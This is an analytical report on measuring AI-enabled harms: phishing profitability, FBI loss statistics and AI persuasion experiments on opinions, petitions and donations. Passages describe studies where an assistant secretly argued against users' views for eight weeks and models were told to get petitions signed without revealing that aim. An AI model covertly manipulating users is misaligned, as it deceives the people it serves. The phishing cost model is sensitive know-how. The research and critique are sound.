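| 0.6% | −$11 | −$33 |
| 2.35% | +$66 | −$18 |
| 7.9% | +$310 | +$27 |

Phishing pays more than the ordinary job once the conversion rate passes about 0.9% at the higher click rate, or 4.6% at the lower one. The 10% figure could easily be too low for current AI, since the university had warned its staff and the emails came from small models.

The assumed minute of human work per email matters at least as much as the click rate. Even at a 10% click rate and the lowest conversion rate, an email earns about eight cents and costs five before labor. The loss comes entirely from paying someone for that minute, although the fully automated system needed no human work on individual emails. If one person could oversee 600 emails an hour instead of 60, the middle result in the last column would change from a loss of $18 to a profit of $127.

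Counting labour time can also reverse a ranking based on click rate. In the study by Czybik and colleagues, the human writer got clicks from 24% of recipients, more than twice the AI's rate, but spent up to seven minutes on each. At seven minutes per email and the median conversion rate, the human's emails make a loss of about $28 an hour, compared with $18 for the AI's.

For phishers in poorer countries, the model uses the global average wage of $2.25 an hour. All three results are then profits at a 53.8% click rate. At a 10% click rate, one is a loss of about 35 cents and the other two are profits of $14 and $59. But the phisher must also recover the cost of building the system, which Heiding and colleagues estimate at $16,120. At the median conversion rate, this takes 9,878 emails if 53.8% of recipients click, but about 69,000 if 10% do.

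All these profit estimates exclude the time it takes to turn a click into money, and Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes them too high. If Florêncio and Herley are right about mules, the omission is serious, because in the model, profits grow with every extra email even when the phisher has no way to collect the money.

### Comparing the conversion rates

The 7.42% that Oest and colleagues measured is close to the highest marketing rate, 7.9%. Using it in the model with a 10% click rate gives a profit of $23 an hour at the American wage. It comes from real phishing, but it is not a direct replacement for the marketing rates because it has a different denominator.

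The conversion rate in the model should be the share of all clicks that earn the attacker money. Oest and colleagues instead calculated their rate among distinct people who had reached a phishing page and already had an account with the company it imitated. Many people who click on a phishing email have no such account. If only half of those who click had one, and the others earned the attacker nothing, the conversion rate would fall to 3.7% and the $23 profit would become a loss of about $7.

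Counting each person once, rather than each visit, also raises the rate. A customer who visited four phishing pages during the year and then suffered one fraud counts as one victim out of one visitor, but only one of the four visits led to a loss. The numerators also differ, because a fraudulent transaction that the company later reverses may earn the thief nothing.

Among the customers who suffered fraud, 64% also had their login details appear in a public dump of stolen data, on average about a week after their visit. If criminals sold some of those details or used them on other sites, their total income per victim could be higher than the company's records would show.

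The marketing rates use another denominator, the number of visitors to a legitimate business. A study could replace these rates by following every click on a sample of real phishing emails and recording how much money the attacker kept.

### What official loss figures count

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025, with total losses of $20.9 billion. Phishing and spoofing accounted for $215.8 million of those losses, or about $1,127 per phishing or spoofing complaint. This average is eight times the payoff in the profit model, but it would be wrong to use it there because people who lose a small amount may not file a complaint, while others report phishing emails that cost them nothing.

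The phishing total also leaves out losses that began with phishing but appear under another crime type, such as ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays). The ransomware total of $32 million is too low because it excludes lost business, staff time and repairs. The complaints listed by crime type add up to 768,452, only about three-quarters of all complaints.

Changes over time can be just as misleading. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 or over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while phishing complaints from all ages fell by about a third. A change in how people complained, or in how the FBI recorded their ages, is a much more likely explanation than older people becoming 17 times as vulnerable in two years.

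Most fraud probably goes unreported. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) compares an estimate of $150 billion with the FBI's figure of $20.9 billion, a ratio of about seven. Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026) gives $15.9 billion in reported scam losses and estimates of more than $500 billion a year, a ratio of over 30. The two comparisons may not cover the same crimes, but the difference between the ratios shows how much the estimates depend on the method used.

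Some victims stay silent because they are ashamed. In the Fortune article, by journalists from the Associated Press and FRONTLINE, a man who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings asked not to be identified by his full name because he was too ashamed to tell most of his family. Other victims don't yet know they have anything to report. In 2025, the FBI contacted 3,780 people caught up in cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them had not realised it was a scam. The FBI referred 38 of the 3,780 to a specialist for suicide intervention, and totals of dollars lost don't measure that kind of harm.

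Reported losses can also be too high. The $1.4 billion recorded for recovery scams, in which criminals offer to get back money a victim has already lost, may include the losses from the original scam.

A few very large losses make it hard to correct for underreporting with a survey. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 victims lose $100 each and the other ten lose $100,000 each. The average loss is $1,099, and the ten account for 91% of the money lost. A random survey of 200 of these victims has about an 11% chance of including none of the ten, in which case it would put the average at $100. If it included four, it would put the average at $2,098. Multiplying either result by the number of victims in a country could produce an error of billions of dollars. Herley, in *Everything You Know About Password-Stealing Is Wrong*, calls the methods behind widely quoted cybercrime estimates "absurdly bad".

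### Losses attributed to AI

The FBI's 2025 report includes a section on AI for the first time. The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams account for $632 million of this, while phishing and spoofing account for only $10 million.

A complaint counts as AI-related if it refers to AI. This definition misses victims who didn't know that a scammer was using AI, and the FBI believes there are many. But it could include someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading" product run entirely by people.

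The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. This is partly because investment scams, which cause large losses, make up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Among investment scams alone, the averages are closer, at about $145,000 for AI-related complaints and $118,000 overall. The remaining gap could exist because AI helps scammers take more money, or because people who lose more investigate what happened and describe it in more detail, which makes them more likely to mention AI.

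SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably right for losses in which criminals used AI somewhere, but not necessarily for losses that AI caused. A scammer who uses a chatbot to write messages might have stolen the same amount without it. If a gang steals $12 million with AI's help but would have stolen $10 million without it, all $12 million involved AI, but AI caused only $2 million of the losses. A complaint form can't separate the two amounts because the victim can't know what the gang would have stolen without AI.

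## Opinion change in AI persuasion studies

Persuasion researchers randomly assign participants to talk to a persuasive model or not, so they can estimate what participants would have thought without AI. Most studies resemble the one by Akbulut and colleagues, in which participants rate their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The control group usually has no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

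Researchers need the control group because people's answers change even when nobody tries to persuade them. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland for *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In Canada, they asked supporters of Mark Carney how likely they were to vote, before and after a conversation with a pro-Carney chatbot. Those who began below 100% went up by 5.4 points on average, while those who began at 100% went down by 1.2. Some of this would probably have happened without a chatbot, because people who start at 100% can only stay there or fall, and people who give an unusually low first answer tend to give a higher one next time. Across all Carney supporters, the estimated effect of the pro-Carney chatbot was only about half a point, which could easily be chance.

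*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, covering 76,977 participants in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. A summary of the published version gives 42,357 participants, perhaps because many people took part more than once. The persuasive conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average, and the average effect was 9.4 points. The paper labels its effects "pp", for percentage points, but they are points on the agreement scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

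That average covers models ranging from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5. The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and extra training would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points. Even the strongest of these models date from early 2025, so neither figure is a good guide to current models.

### What a ten-point shift can mean

Suppose 100 people rate a policy, and anyone above 50 counts as a supporter. Here are three invented ways to get an average shift of 10 points:

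| | Before | After | New supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves a little | All at 35 | All at 45 | 0 |
| A few people move a lot | All at 35 | 20 at 85, 80 at 35 | 20 |
| Everyone moves a little, near the middle | All at 45 | All at 55 | 100 |

A study that reports only the average shift in opinion doesn't show how many people changed sides. In the published peer review of Lin and colleagues' manuscript, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee noted that someone who goes from 100 to 98 has barely moved, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. The researchers pointed to a separate question about how people would vote. In the US experiment, candidate preference shifted by an average of about 3 points on the scale, and about 2 in every 100 people changed their stated vote in the direction the chatbot argued. In Canada and Poland, roughly 10 in every 100 people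 who had initially favoured the other candidate did so.

The scale in these experiments had one candidate at each end, so the middle is hard to interpret. Two other referees noted that a rating of 50 could mean that someone likes both candidates equally, dislikes both or doesn't care.

The average effect also depends on how many participants already agreed with the statement being argued for. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average effect was 9.4 points, but it was 15.2 points among people who disagreed with the statement at the start. A model will therefore tend to look less persuasive on an issue that most participants already support.

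People can also become less sure of an opinion without changing it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their views on issues such as housing and immigration, but reports no evidence that an AI could increase it. A study that measures only which side people are on could miss this loss of confidence.

None of these scales distinguishes manipulation from good argument. A 10-point shift gets the same score whether it follows accurate evidence or false claims. This matters because 29.7% of the factual claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' most persuasive conditions were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

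### Persuasive compared with what?

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave some participants a 200-word persuasive message instead of a conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by 2.9 points more than its written message did, an advantage of 41%. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 3.6 points, or 52%. These figures imply that the written messages moved opinion by about 7 points. A conversation therefore moved opinion by about 10 points compared with no persuasion, but by only about 3 compared with a short text by the same model.

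Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were "not clearly more persuasive" than a generic one. This doesn't necessarily contradict the larger study, since a 3-point advantage is easy to miss. If ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread) of 25 points, a study needs about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that advantage, or fewer if it adjusts for people's first ratings.

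Lin and colleagues compared each chatbot with one arguing for the other side, which makes the effect look larger than a comparison with a neutral conversation would. After talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, people were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Kamala Harris than people who had talked to the pro-Trump one. Within the pro-Harris group, that likelihood rose by 2.1 points from before the conversation to after it. The remaining difference of about one point presumably came from the pro-Trump chatbot pushing people away from Harris. The smaller figure is the better estimate of what a campaign's own chatbot would add, though it also lacks a neutral control group.

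Advertisements are another common comparison. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Yet in their reply to the referees, the researchers called their effects "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the US. Both descriptions are fair, because the advertisements' average effect was so small that quadrupling it adds only about 3 points on a 100-point scale.

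In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. However, a chatbot needs people to reply, whereas an advertisement can reach people who didn't ask to see it.

### What remains after a month

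Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. If that effect was about 10 points, as the comparison with written messages implies, about 4 points lasted. In Lin and colleagues' US experiment, about 34% of the effect remained after 41 days, or roughly 1 point of the initial 3.

The two percentages are similar, but one represents about four times as much lasting change as the other. A study that reports the share of an effect that remains should also report how many points remain. An immediate rating is useful for comparing two models, but it can greatly overstate how much a conversation in September would affect an election in November.

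### Covert mentions and open persuasion

In all of these experiments, the participants had agreed to talk about politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a general assistant, recruited registered voters by email and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

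For the next eight weeks, the assistant in the covert group argued against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when a conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant. At the end, each person in one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else had a conversation about autumn.

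| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Index of three questions | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| The same shift on a scale from 1 to 5 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for a monthly payment, as yes or no | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation's effect looks about 10 times as large as the covert effect on the index (first row) and 21 times as large on the last row. The index comparison is more reliable, because the covert effect of 1 point in the last row has a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7. Even on the index, the interval for the covert effect only just reaches zero at its lower end.

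The 21-point result also looks larger than the other two results for the same conversation. A move of 0.49 on a scale from 1 to 5 equals about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, close to the 15.2 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found among people who disagreed at the start. The yes-or-no figure is higher because it counts people who crossed the cutoff between support and opposition, and the researchers counted neutral answers as votes against the payment. Most participants started as supporters, and a mild supporter who moved one step to neutral counted as a lost vote.

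The two treatments differed in much more than secrecy. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. When it came up, the sentences naming it totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The covert assistant made its point in passing, while the open chatbot stayed on the subject and answered objections. People answered the survey immediately after the open conversation, but days or weeks after most of the covert mentions.

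Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap between the covert and open effects. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 among those who heard the argument because of their assignment. This is about twice the original estimate, but the open conversation's effect is still about five times as large.

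Forgetting may explain some of the rest. Among people who had an opening for a basic income conversation in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14, about two-fifths of the open effect. These people also differed from the others in what they talked about and when, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forgetting.

Velez and colleagues also report that people with more opportunities for persuasion were no more persuaded, but the evidence for this is weak. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had about 1.9 persuasive conversations each, and the bottom third had 0.8. If every conversation had the same small effect, the expected difference would be only about 0.01 for each standard deviation of predicted openings. The 95% interval runs from −0.045 to 0.038, so the experiment couldn't have detected a difference that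 small.

The same researchers found an effect between these two extremes in another test. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had similar instructions to present social media favourably to some people and to give others a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.10 three weeks later. Subtle instructions can therefore have a larger effect when people spend a whole conversation on the topic, although this test covered a different issue and used a different comparison group.

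### From paid attention to a real audience

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change under "enforced exposure". Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could have stopped after two turns and still been paid, yet they averaged seven. This is decent evidence that people will continue a political conversation once they are in it, but it reveals little about how many would start one without being paid. *How do AI models persuade?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute, which helped run the study, says this remains unclear.

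Conversations about elections are rare in everyday use. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis which found that they made up about 0.51% of US conversations with its Claude chatbot in the last week of September 2026. Requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%. The share of people who have such conversations is larger, because one person can have many conversations. If every conversation had a 0.51% chance of being about elections, someone who had 65 conversations, the average in the covert group, would have about a 28% chance of at least one about elections.

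The true share is probably lower, because a few politically interested people have many of these conversations. The same pattern appears in the covert group. If the assistant's mentions of basic income had been spread at random, about 89% of people would have seen at least one, but only 60% did.

Reaching even that 60% took some effort. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen a mention, so the researchers added suggested topics and an economics news story to everyone's home page. They also paid participants for having at least ten conversations a week.

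To estimate the effect on a whole population, an analyst has to multiply the effect of a conversation by the share of people who would start and finish one. Here is an invented example. A campaign invites a million voters to talk to its chatbot, which openly argues for a policy. Of these, 2% start the conversation and half of those finish. Assume that the conversation changes the answers of 21% of those who finish, and has no effect on those who leave early:

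1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.21 = 2,100 changed answers

This is 0.21% of the people invited. If half of those who finish already support the policy and so can't be won over, the number falls to 1,050. This is a realistic concern because Lin and colleagues acknowledge that getting a candidate's opponents to talk to a campaign's chatbot would be a major challenge.

Now suppose a company secretly instructs an assistant with a million regular users to argue for the same policy, and support among those users rises by 1 percentage point. That produces 10,000 changed answers, almost five times as many as the campaign's open chatbot. The 1-point average already includes users who never heard the argument, so it doesn't need to be multiplied by the share who did. The open chatbot would change more answers only if more than about 4.8% of its audience finished the conversation.

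This comparison is uncertain, because the true covert effect on the yes-or-no question could be zero and the company would have to match the level of use that Velez and colleagues paid for. But it shows why a treatment ten times as strong per person isn't necessarily the greater risk to a population. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would need open persuasion to have a meaningful effect. That is true for each user, but it doesn't establish which method would change more minds in total.

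*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates receiving a message from accepting it, and compares the cost of persuading voters with chatbots and with ordinary campaigning. In the invented example, if each invitation costs 5 cents, the campaign spends $50,000, or about $24 per changed answer. If only 40% of the changes last until the election, each lasting change costs about $60. Paying people to take part would be simpler but more expensive. At the $10 that Velez and colleagues paid for the final survey, a 21-point effect costs about $48 per changed answer, before accounting for any changes that fade.

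A company that already runs a popular assistant pays almost nothing to reach each user, but it may lose customers. Members of the covert group were slightly less willing than the control group to keep using the assistant or recommend it to a friend (by 0.11 standard deviations each), though they had not used it less during the eight weeks.

### Guessing the purpose

Participants who work out what a study is testing may give the answer they think the researchers want. The risk is highest when they rate an opinion, hear arguments against it and immediately rate it again. According to Nature Asia (2025), Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open chatbot's average rating for "trying to persuade me" was 1.55 standard deviations higher than that of a chatbot that discussed autumn with other participants. The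 covert assistant's was 0.13 higher. Some of the difference between the open chatbot's effect and the covert assistant's could therefore come from people going along with an obvious purpose.

There are two good replies to this objection. First, someone who changed an answer only to be helpful has little reason to repeat it a month later, but more than a third of the effect lasted that long in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. Some people may have remembered their earlier answer and wanted to be consistent, though. Second, guessing the purpose should affect different kinds of persuasive conversation about equally, but models instructed to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. A wish to please the researchers could inflate both figures, but it doesn't easily explain the difference.

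Knowing a study's purpose can also make people resist persuasion. Velez and colleagues cite research in which a language model became less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. The measured opinion change could therefore be too large or too small. None of these experiments measures the size of this error, which would require giving the same arguments to people with different beliefs about the study's purpose.

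### Who drops out and who takes part

If people who dislike a chatbot's arguments leave before the final rating, the remaining ratings will overstate how persuasive it is. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of people dropped out after being assigned to a condition, and the rate may have varied between conditions. The main results held when the researchers repeated the analysis as if everyone who left had kept their original opinion. This much dropout can't explain the average effect. Even if 3.5% of the persuaded group had left and all of them had moved 100 points the other way, an effect of 9.4 points would still be about 5.6.

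Missing responses could much more easily erase the tiny covert effect. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, 81% of each group answered the final survey, and reassuringly, the people who answered were similar across the groups. But if the missing 19% of the covert group had moved 0.15 standard deviations away from the assistant's position, the effect of 0.034 would disappear.

Studies lose far more people before the experiment begins. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million registered voters, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in 1,000. This doesn't bias the comparison between groups, because random assignment came later, but the results may not apply to people who would never sign up. When a referee raised a similar objection to their experiments, Lin and colleagues accepted that people who choose to take part in AI studies may be easier to persuade.

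Velez and colleagues' results fit that suspicion. Before the main experiment, they tested open persuasion about basic income on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The effects there were 0.56 standard deviations for one model and 0.82 for another, compared with 0.36 for the voters they recruited by email. Differences in the chatbots or the questions could explain part of this gap, so it doesn't prove that paid survey-takers are easier to persuade. All these figures measure stated opinions, which don't always change in step with behaviour, as *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) notes.

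## Signing, donating and other actions after AI persuasion

Several of the researchers behind the largest opinion experiments have also tested whether AI can change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two preregistered experiments, meaning that the team published its plans before collecting data. The experiments produced 17,950 responses from 14,779 people in the UK. Each participant exchanged a few messages with a language model. In most groups, the researchers told the model to get the person to sign a petition without revealing that aim. The control group discussed a neutral topic such as recycling.

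The petitions were real and covered subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the voting system. After the conversation, a pop-up window invited participants to sign by entering their name and email address, which went straight to the petition's website. Persuasion raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points.

The first experiment, with 8,000 people, recorded several other outcomes:

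| Outcome | How the researchers recorded it | Cost to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Support for the petition and for the organisation behind it, on 7-point scales | None |
| Donation | Any part of a study bonus of £0.50, £1, £2 or £4 | Part of the bonus |
| Effort | Repetitive clicks that each earned the organisation 3p, up to £3 | Up to 100 dull clicks |
| Choice of charity | Whether people redirected the money raised to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator | None |

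The paper describes the effects on behaviour as sizable, but the 19.7-point figure applies only to signing, not to donations or clicks, which are measured on different scales and require different amounts of effort or money. The second experiment, with 9,950 people, again used signing as its main outcome, and also let participants direct 25p to the petition's organisation, to GiveWell or to neither. That choice shows which cause people prefer, but not whether they would give up anything for it.

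The researchers did not store the names and addresses, so they can't tell how many people entered false details. Phishing tests that discard passwords have the same limitation. False signatures would inflate the effect only if they were more common after persuasion, perhaps because some people wanted to satisfy a pushy chatbot without joining a mailing list.

### Effects on opinion and effects on action

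The experiments found no evidence of a correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. The correlation was measured across groups, to test whether the kinds of conversation that moved opinion most also moved behaviour most. It does not show whether the people who changed their minds were more likely to sign, because nobody can observe what one person would have done both with and without the persuasion.

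The correlation's precision therefore depends on how many kinds of conversation the researchers compared, and much less on the 17,950 responses. The second experiment tested eight persuasion strategies, and with eight points, an observed correlation of zero would have a 95% interval from about −0.7 to 0.7. Even with 40 points, such as five models each arguing about eight issues, the interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.3.

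Chance errors in the measured effects make a real link between attitude change and signing harder to detect. Each strategy had about 1,000 participants, which gives its signing rate a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points, and the reported differences between strategies were small. If half of the variation between strategies were noise, for both attitudes and signing, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.3, which an analysis with eight data points could easily miss.

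A ceiling on the attitude scale could also hide a link between attitudes and actions. Someone who already rates a petition 7 out of 7 can't move any higher but can still sign it. For example, a chatbot might raise support for a popular petition by 2 points and signing by 25, but raise support for an unpopular one by 10 points and signing by 12. The petition with the larger effect on attitudes would then have the smaller effect on signing, even if nobody signs a petition they oppose. The researchers favour an explanation of this kind, arguing that changing minds and prompting action are distinct processes that affect different people, and that studies of attitudes alone may overlook people who already agree but haven't yet acted.

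The results for individual strategies give some support to that view. Supplying information drove the effects on attitudes, as in earlier work, but the researchers found no evidence that it drove the effects on behaviour. The second experiment was designed around getting people to act, and all eight of its strategies outperformed the one that had worked best on attitudes. That comparison may be less reliable than it seems, because the second experiment's only other group was the neutral control. The result for the attitude strategy therefore presumably comes from the first experiment, which took place six months earlier with some different models and issues.

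Older research on persuasion suggests the opposite. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) examined 317 studies covering 22 ways of varying a message. It found that the relative effectiveness of the messages was "strikingly similar" whether a study measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. If that held for chatbots, a developer could pick the most persuasive version with a cheap opinion survey. The two findings can both be right, because O'Keefe's pattern comes from hundreds of studies, while eight strategies that all work about equally well provide little variation to correlate. A better test would use conversations that differ widely in their effect on opinion, and enough of them to give a narrow interval.

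### Debaters, canvassers and a £1 bonus

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were typing to a human or an AI. The first three measured opinions on ten British policy questions. In the first two, AI moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral conversation, and beat debaters from the world championships by 6.0 points. In the third, it beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

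Much of this advantage seems to come from speed. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did about as well as debaters who had received coaching. The result therefore applies to typed conversations of a few turns. On a doorstep or a phone call, an AI talking five times as fast as a person would be hard to follow.

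The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After a conversation of about ten minutes, participants could donate any part of a £1 study bonus.

| | Canvassers | AI |
|---|---|---|
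| Participants | 1,019 | 1,528 |
| Extra donation per person, compared with control | 6.6p | 21.3p |
| 95% interval | 1.5p to 11.6p | 16.6p to 26.0p |

The paper gives these effects in percentage points, like the petition result, but each point here means an extra penny per person rather than one more person in every 100.

The AI was "more than 3x" as effective as the canvassers, but the ratio is much less certain than the difference, which was 14.7p with an interval from 11.3p to 18.1p. The control group had only 341 people, so the canvassers' own effect could be close to zero, which makes a ratio based on it unstable. A rough interval for the ratio, calculated from the published figures, is about 2 to 11.

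The AI persuaded 6 more people in every 100 to give something, and the average gift among those who gave was 12.9p larger. These figures imply that most people gave. Even if every donor in the AI group had given the full pound, six extra donors per hundred would account for only 6p of the 14.7p increase in the average donation per person. The other 8.7p must come from larger gifts, which at 12.9p each would take about 67 donors in every 100. So at least two-thirds of the people who talked to a canvasser must have donated, a higher rate than most fundraisers could expect from strangers spending their own money.

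The £1 limit may also hide canvassers' ability to obtain larger donations. AppcoUK raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, an average of about £36.50 each. A canvasser who persuaded one person in 50 to give £36.50 would raise an average of 73p per conversation, more than three times the AI's effect here, but the £1 limit would reduce that to 2p at most. The canvassers were also working in an unfamiliar medium, and they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. The experiment shows that AI was better at obtaining small gifts by text, which may not be what the canvassers were trained to do.

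Still, the AI's effect was nearly twice the canvassers' on opinion and about three times theirs on donations, so the opinion results predicted which persuader would do better on donations, but not by how much. This is weak evidence for O'Keefe's side of the argument, because there were only two kinds of persuader and the AI had different instructions for each task.

About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants back, whether or not they had donated, and gave those who returned a new £1 bonus. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the new decision. The AI's advantage was 1.4p, with an interval from −2.2p to 5.0p, so most of the original 14.7p had gone. This fading matters if the aim is to create regular donors. It matters much less for a single donation than for an opinion, because the charity keeps the money even if the donor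 loses interest.

### From intention to behaviour

Many studies measure only what people say they intend to do. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) combined 47 experiments that had raised people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36.

Suppose that half of a control group intends to act and half of the group acts. If willingness follows a bell curve, an increase of 0.66 standard deviations would raise the share who intend to act to about 75%, while an increase of 0.36 would raise the share who act to about 64%. A study that treated intentions as actions would report a gain of 25 percentage points instead of 14.

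The true gap between effects on intentions and effects on behaviour may be smaller, because the review included only experiments in which the treatment had significantly increased intentions. That rule favours experiments where chance inflated the effect on intentions, but it doesn't favour inflated effects on behaviour in the same way. *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions*, another meta-analysis, looked at experiments that changed people's attitudes to health. Intentions rose by 0.48 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.38, about four-fifths as much. Researchers can't assume that either review's fraction holds for a chatbot study.

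*Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a study of vaccination in Hong Kong, cites a different figure that is sometimes used for the same purpose: about 47% of people who intend to act fail to do so. This rate covers everyone with an intention, including those who had it before any persuasion. People whom a chatbot has just talked into an intention may be less likely to follow through than people who have held it for years.

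*The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) gives several reasons why people don't act on their intentions, including forgetting, missing the opportunity and having second thoughts. In one experiment it cites, 8% of healthy young people forgot an intended action after a delay of only five seconds, and 24% forgot when their attention was divided. The paper also finds that people are more likely to act on an intention when the action is easy. A pop-up that appears right after the conversation removes nearly all of these obstacles. If half of the extra signers would never have found the petition themselves, the 19.7-point gain would shrink to about 10 points.

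The questions may also prompt some of the behaviour. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) combined 116 tests and found that asking people whether they intend to do something slightly increases the chance that they do it. Everyone in the petition experiments, including the control group, rated their support for the petition before deciding whether to sign, so this effect should largely cancel out when the groups are compared. It could still make signing rates in both groups higher than they would be outside the experiments.

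Intentions can still be a useful outcome measure. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Dablander et al*, defend a climate study that measured only intentions. They agree that changing behaviour is a key goal but argue that it isn't the only valid one. Their position is reasonable as long as nobody later cites the change in intentions as a change in behaviour.

### Ranking actions by their cost

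Actions differ in what they cost and in how much of the work the researchers have already done for the participant.

| Action | What the person gives up | What the study makes easier |
|---|---|---|
| Saying one would act | Nothing | Everything after the decision |
| Signing during the study | A minute, a name and an email address | Finding the petition and remembering to sign |
| Giving up part of a bonus | Usually a few pounds at most | Finding the charity, paying, and having the money to spare |
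| Acting later with one's own money | Money, time and some planning | Little or nothing |

The order isn't strict. Someone who guards their email address may find it easier to give away 50p than to sign, and some people may find 100 dull clicks harder than either. AI studies mostly use measures from the middle two rows, as Akbulut and colleagues do with their petition and bonus tasks. The last row has the least evidence. The follow-up to the donation study came months later, but the study again supplied the money.

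People are more generous with money they have been given than with money they have earned. When Li, Liang and colleagues (2018) asked 188 students to donate from either a windfall or money earned from a task, those with a windfall gave more. Umer, Kurosaki and Iwasaki (2022) found the same in a meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, *Unearned endowment and charity recipient lead to higher donations*. *Does observability affect prosociality?* cites several papers suggesting that people are less generous in the field than in the laboratory.

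A bonus for taking part is something between a windfall and a wage. Participants have spent time on the study, but they may not think of the bonus as income until it reaches their account. The control group has the same bonus, so the randomised comparison is still fair, but the size of the effect may differ when people give their own money. If people would give a tenth as much from their own pockets, with or without persuasion, the AI's 21p would become about 2p per person. The ratio between the AI's result and the canvassers' would stay the same, so it is safer to apply elsewhere than the amount in pence, despite its wide interval.

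### Real effects that a study can miss

Demanding actions create the opposite problem, because so few people take them that a real effect can be very hard to detect. The table below assumes that willingness to act follows a bell curve, that a conversation raises everyone's willingness by half a standard deviation, and that only the difficulty of the action changes.

| Would act anyway | Act after the conversation | Gain | Ratio |
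|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 19 points | 1.4 |
| 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 4.8 |

The conversation is equally persuasive in each row. Researchers studying the easiest action would report a large effect. With 300 people in each group, researchers studying the hardest action would expect one or two people to act after persuasion and probably nobody in the control group. They would find no significant effect, even though the conversation had made the action almost five times as likely. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, they would need about 3,100 people in each group. This is a floor effect, in which the outcome starts so close to zero that it has little room to show a difference between groups.

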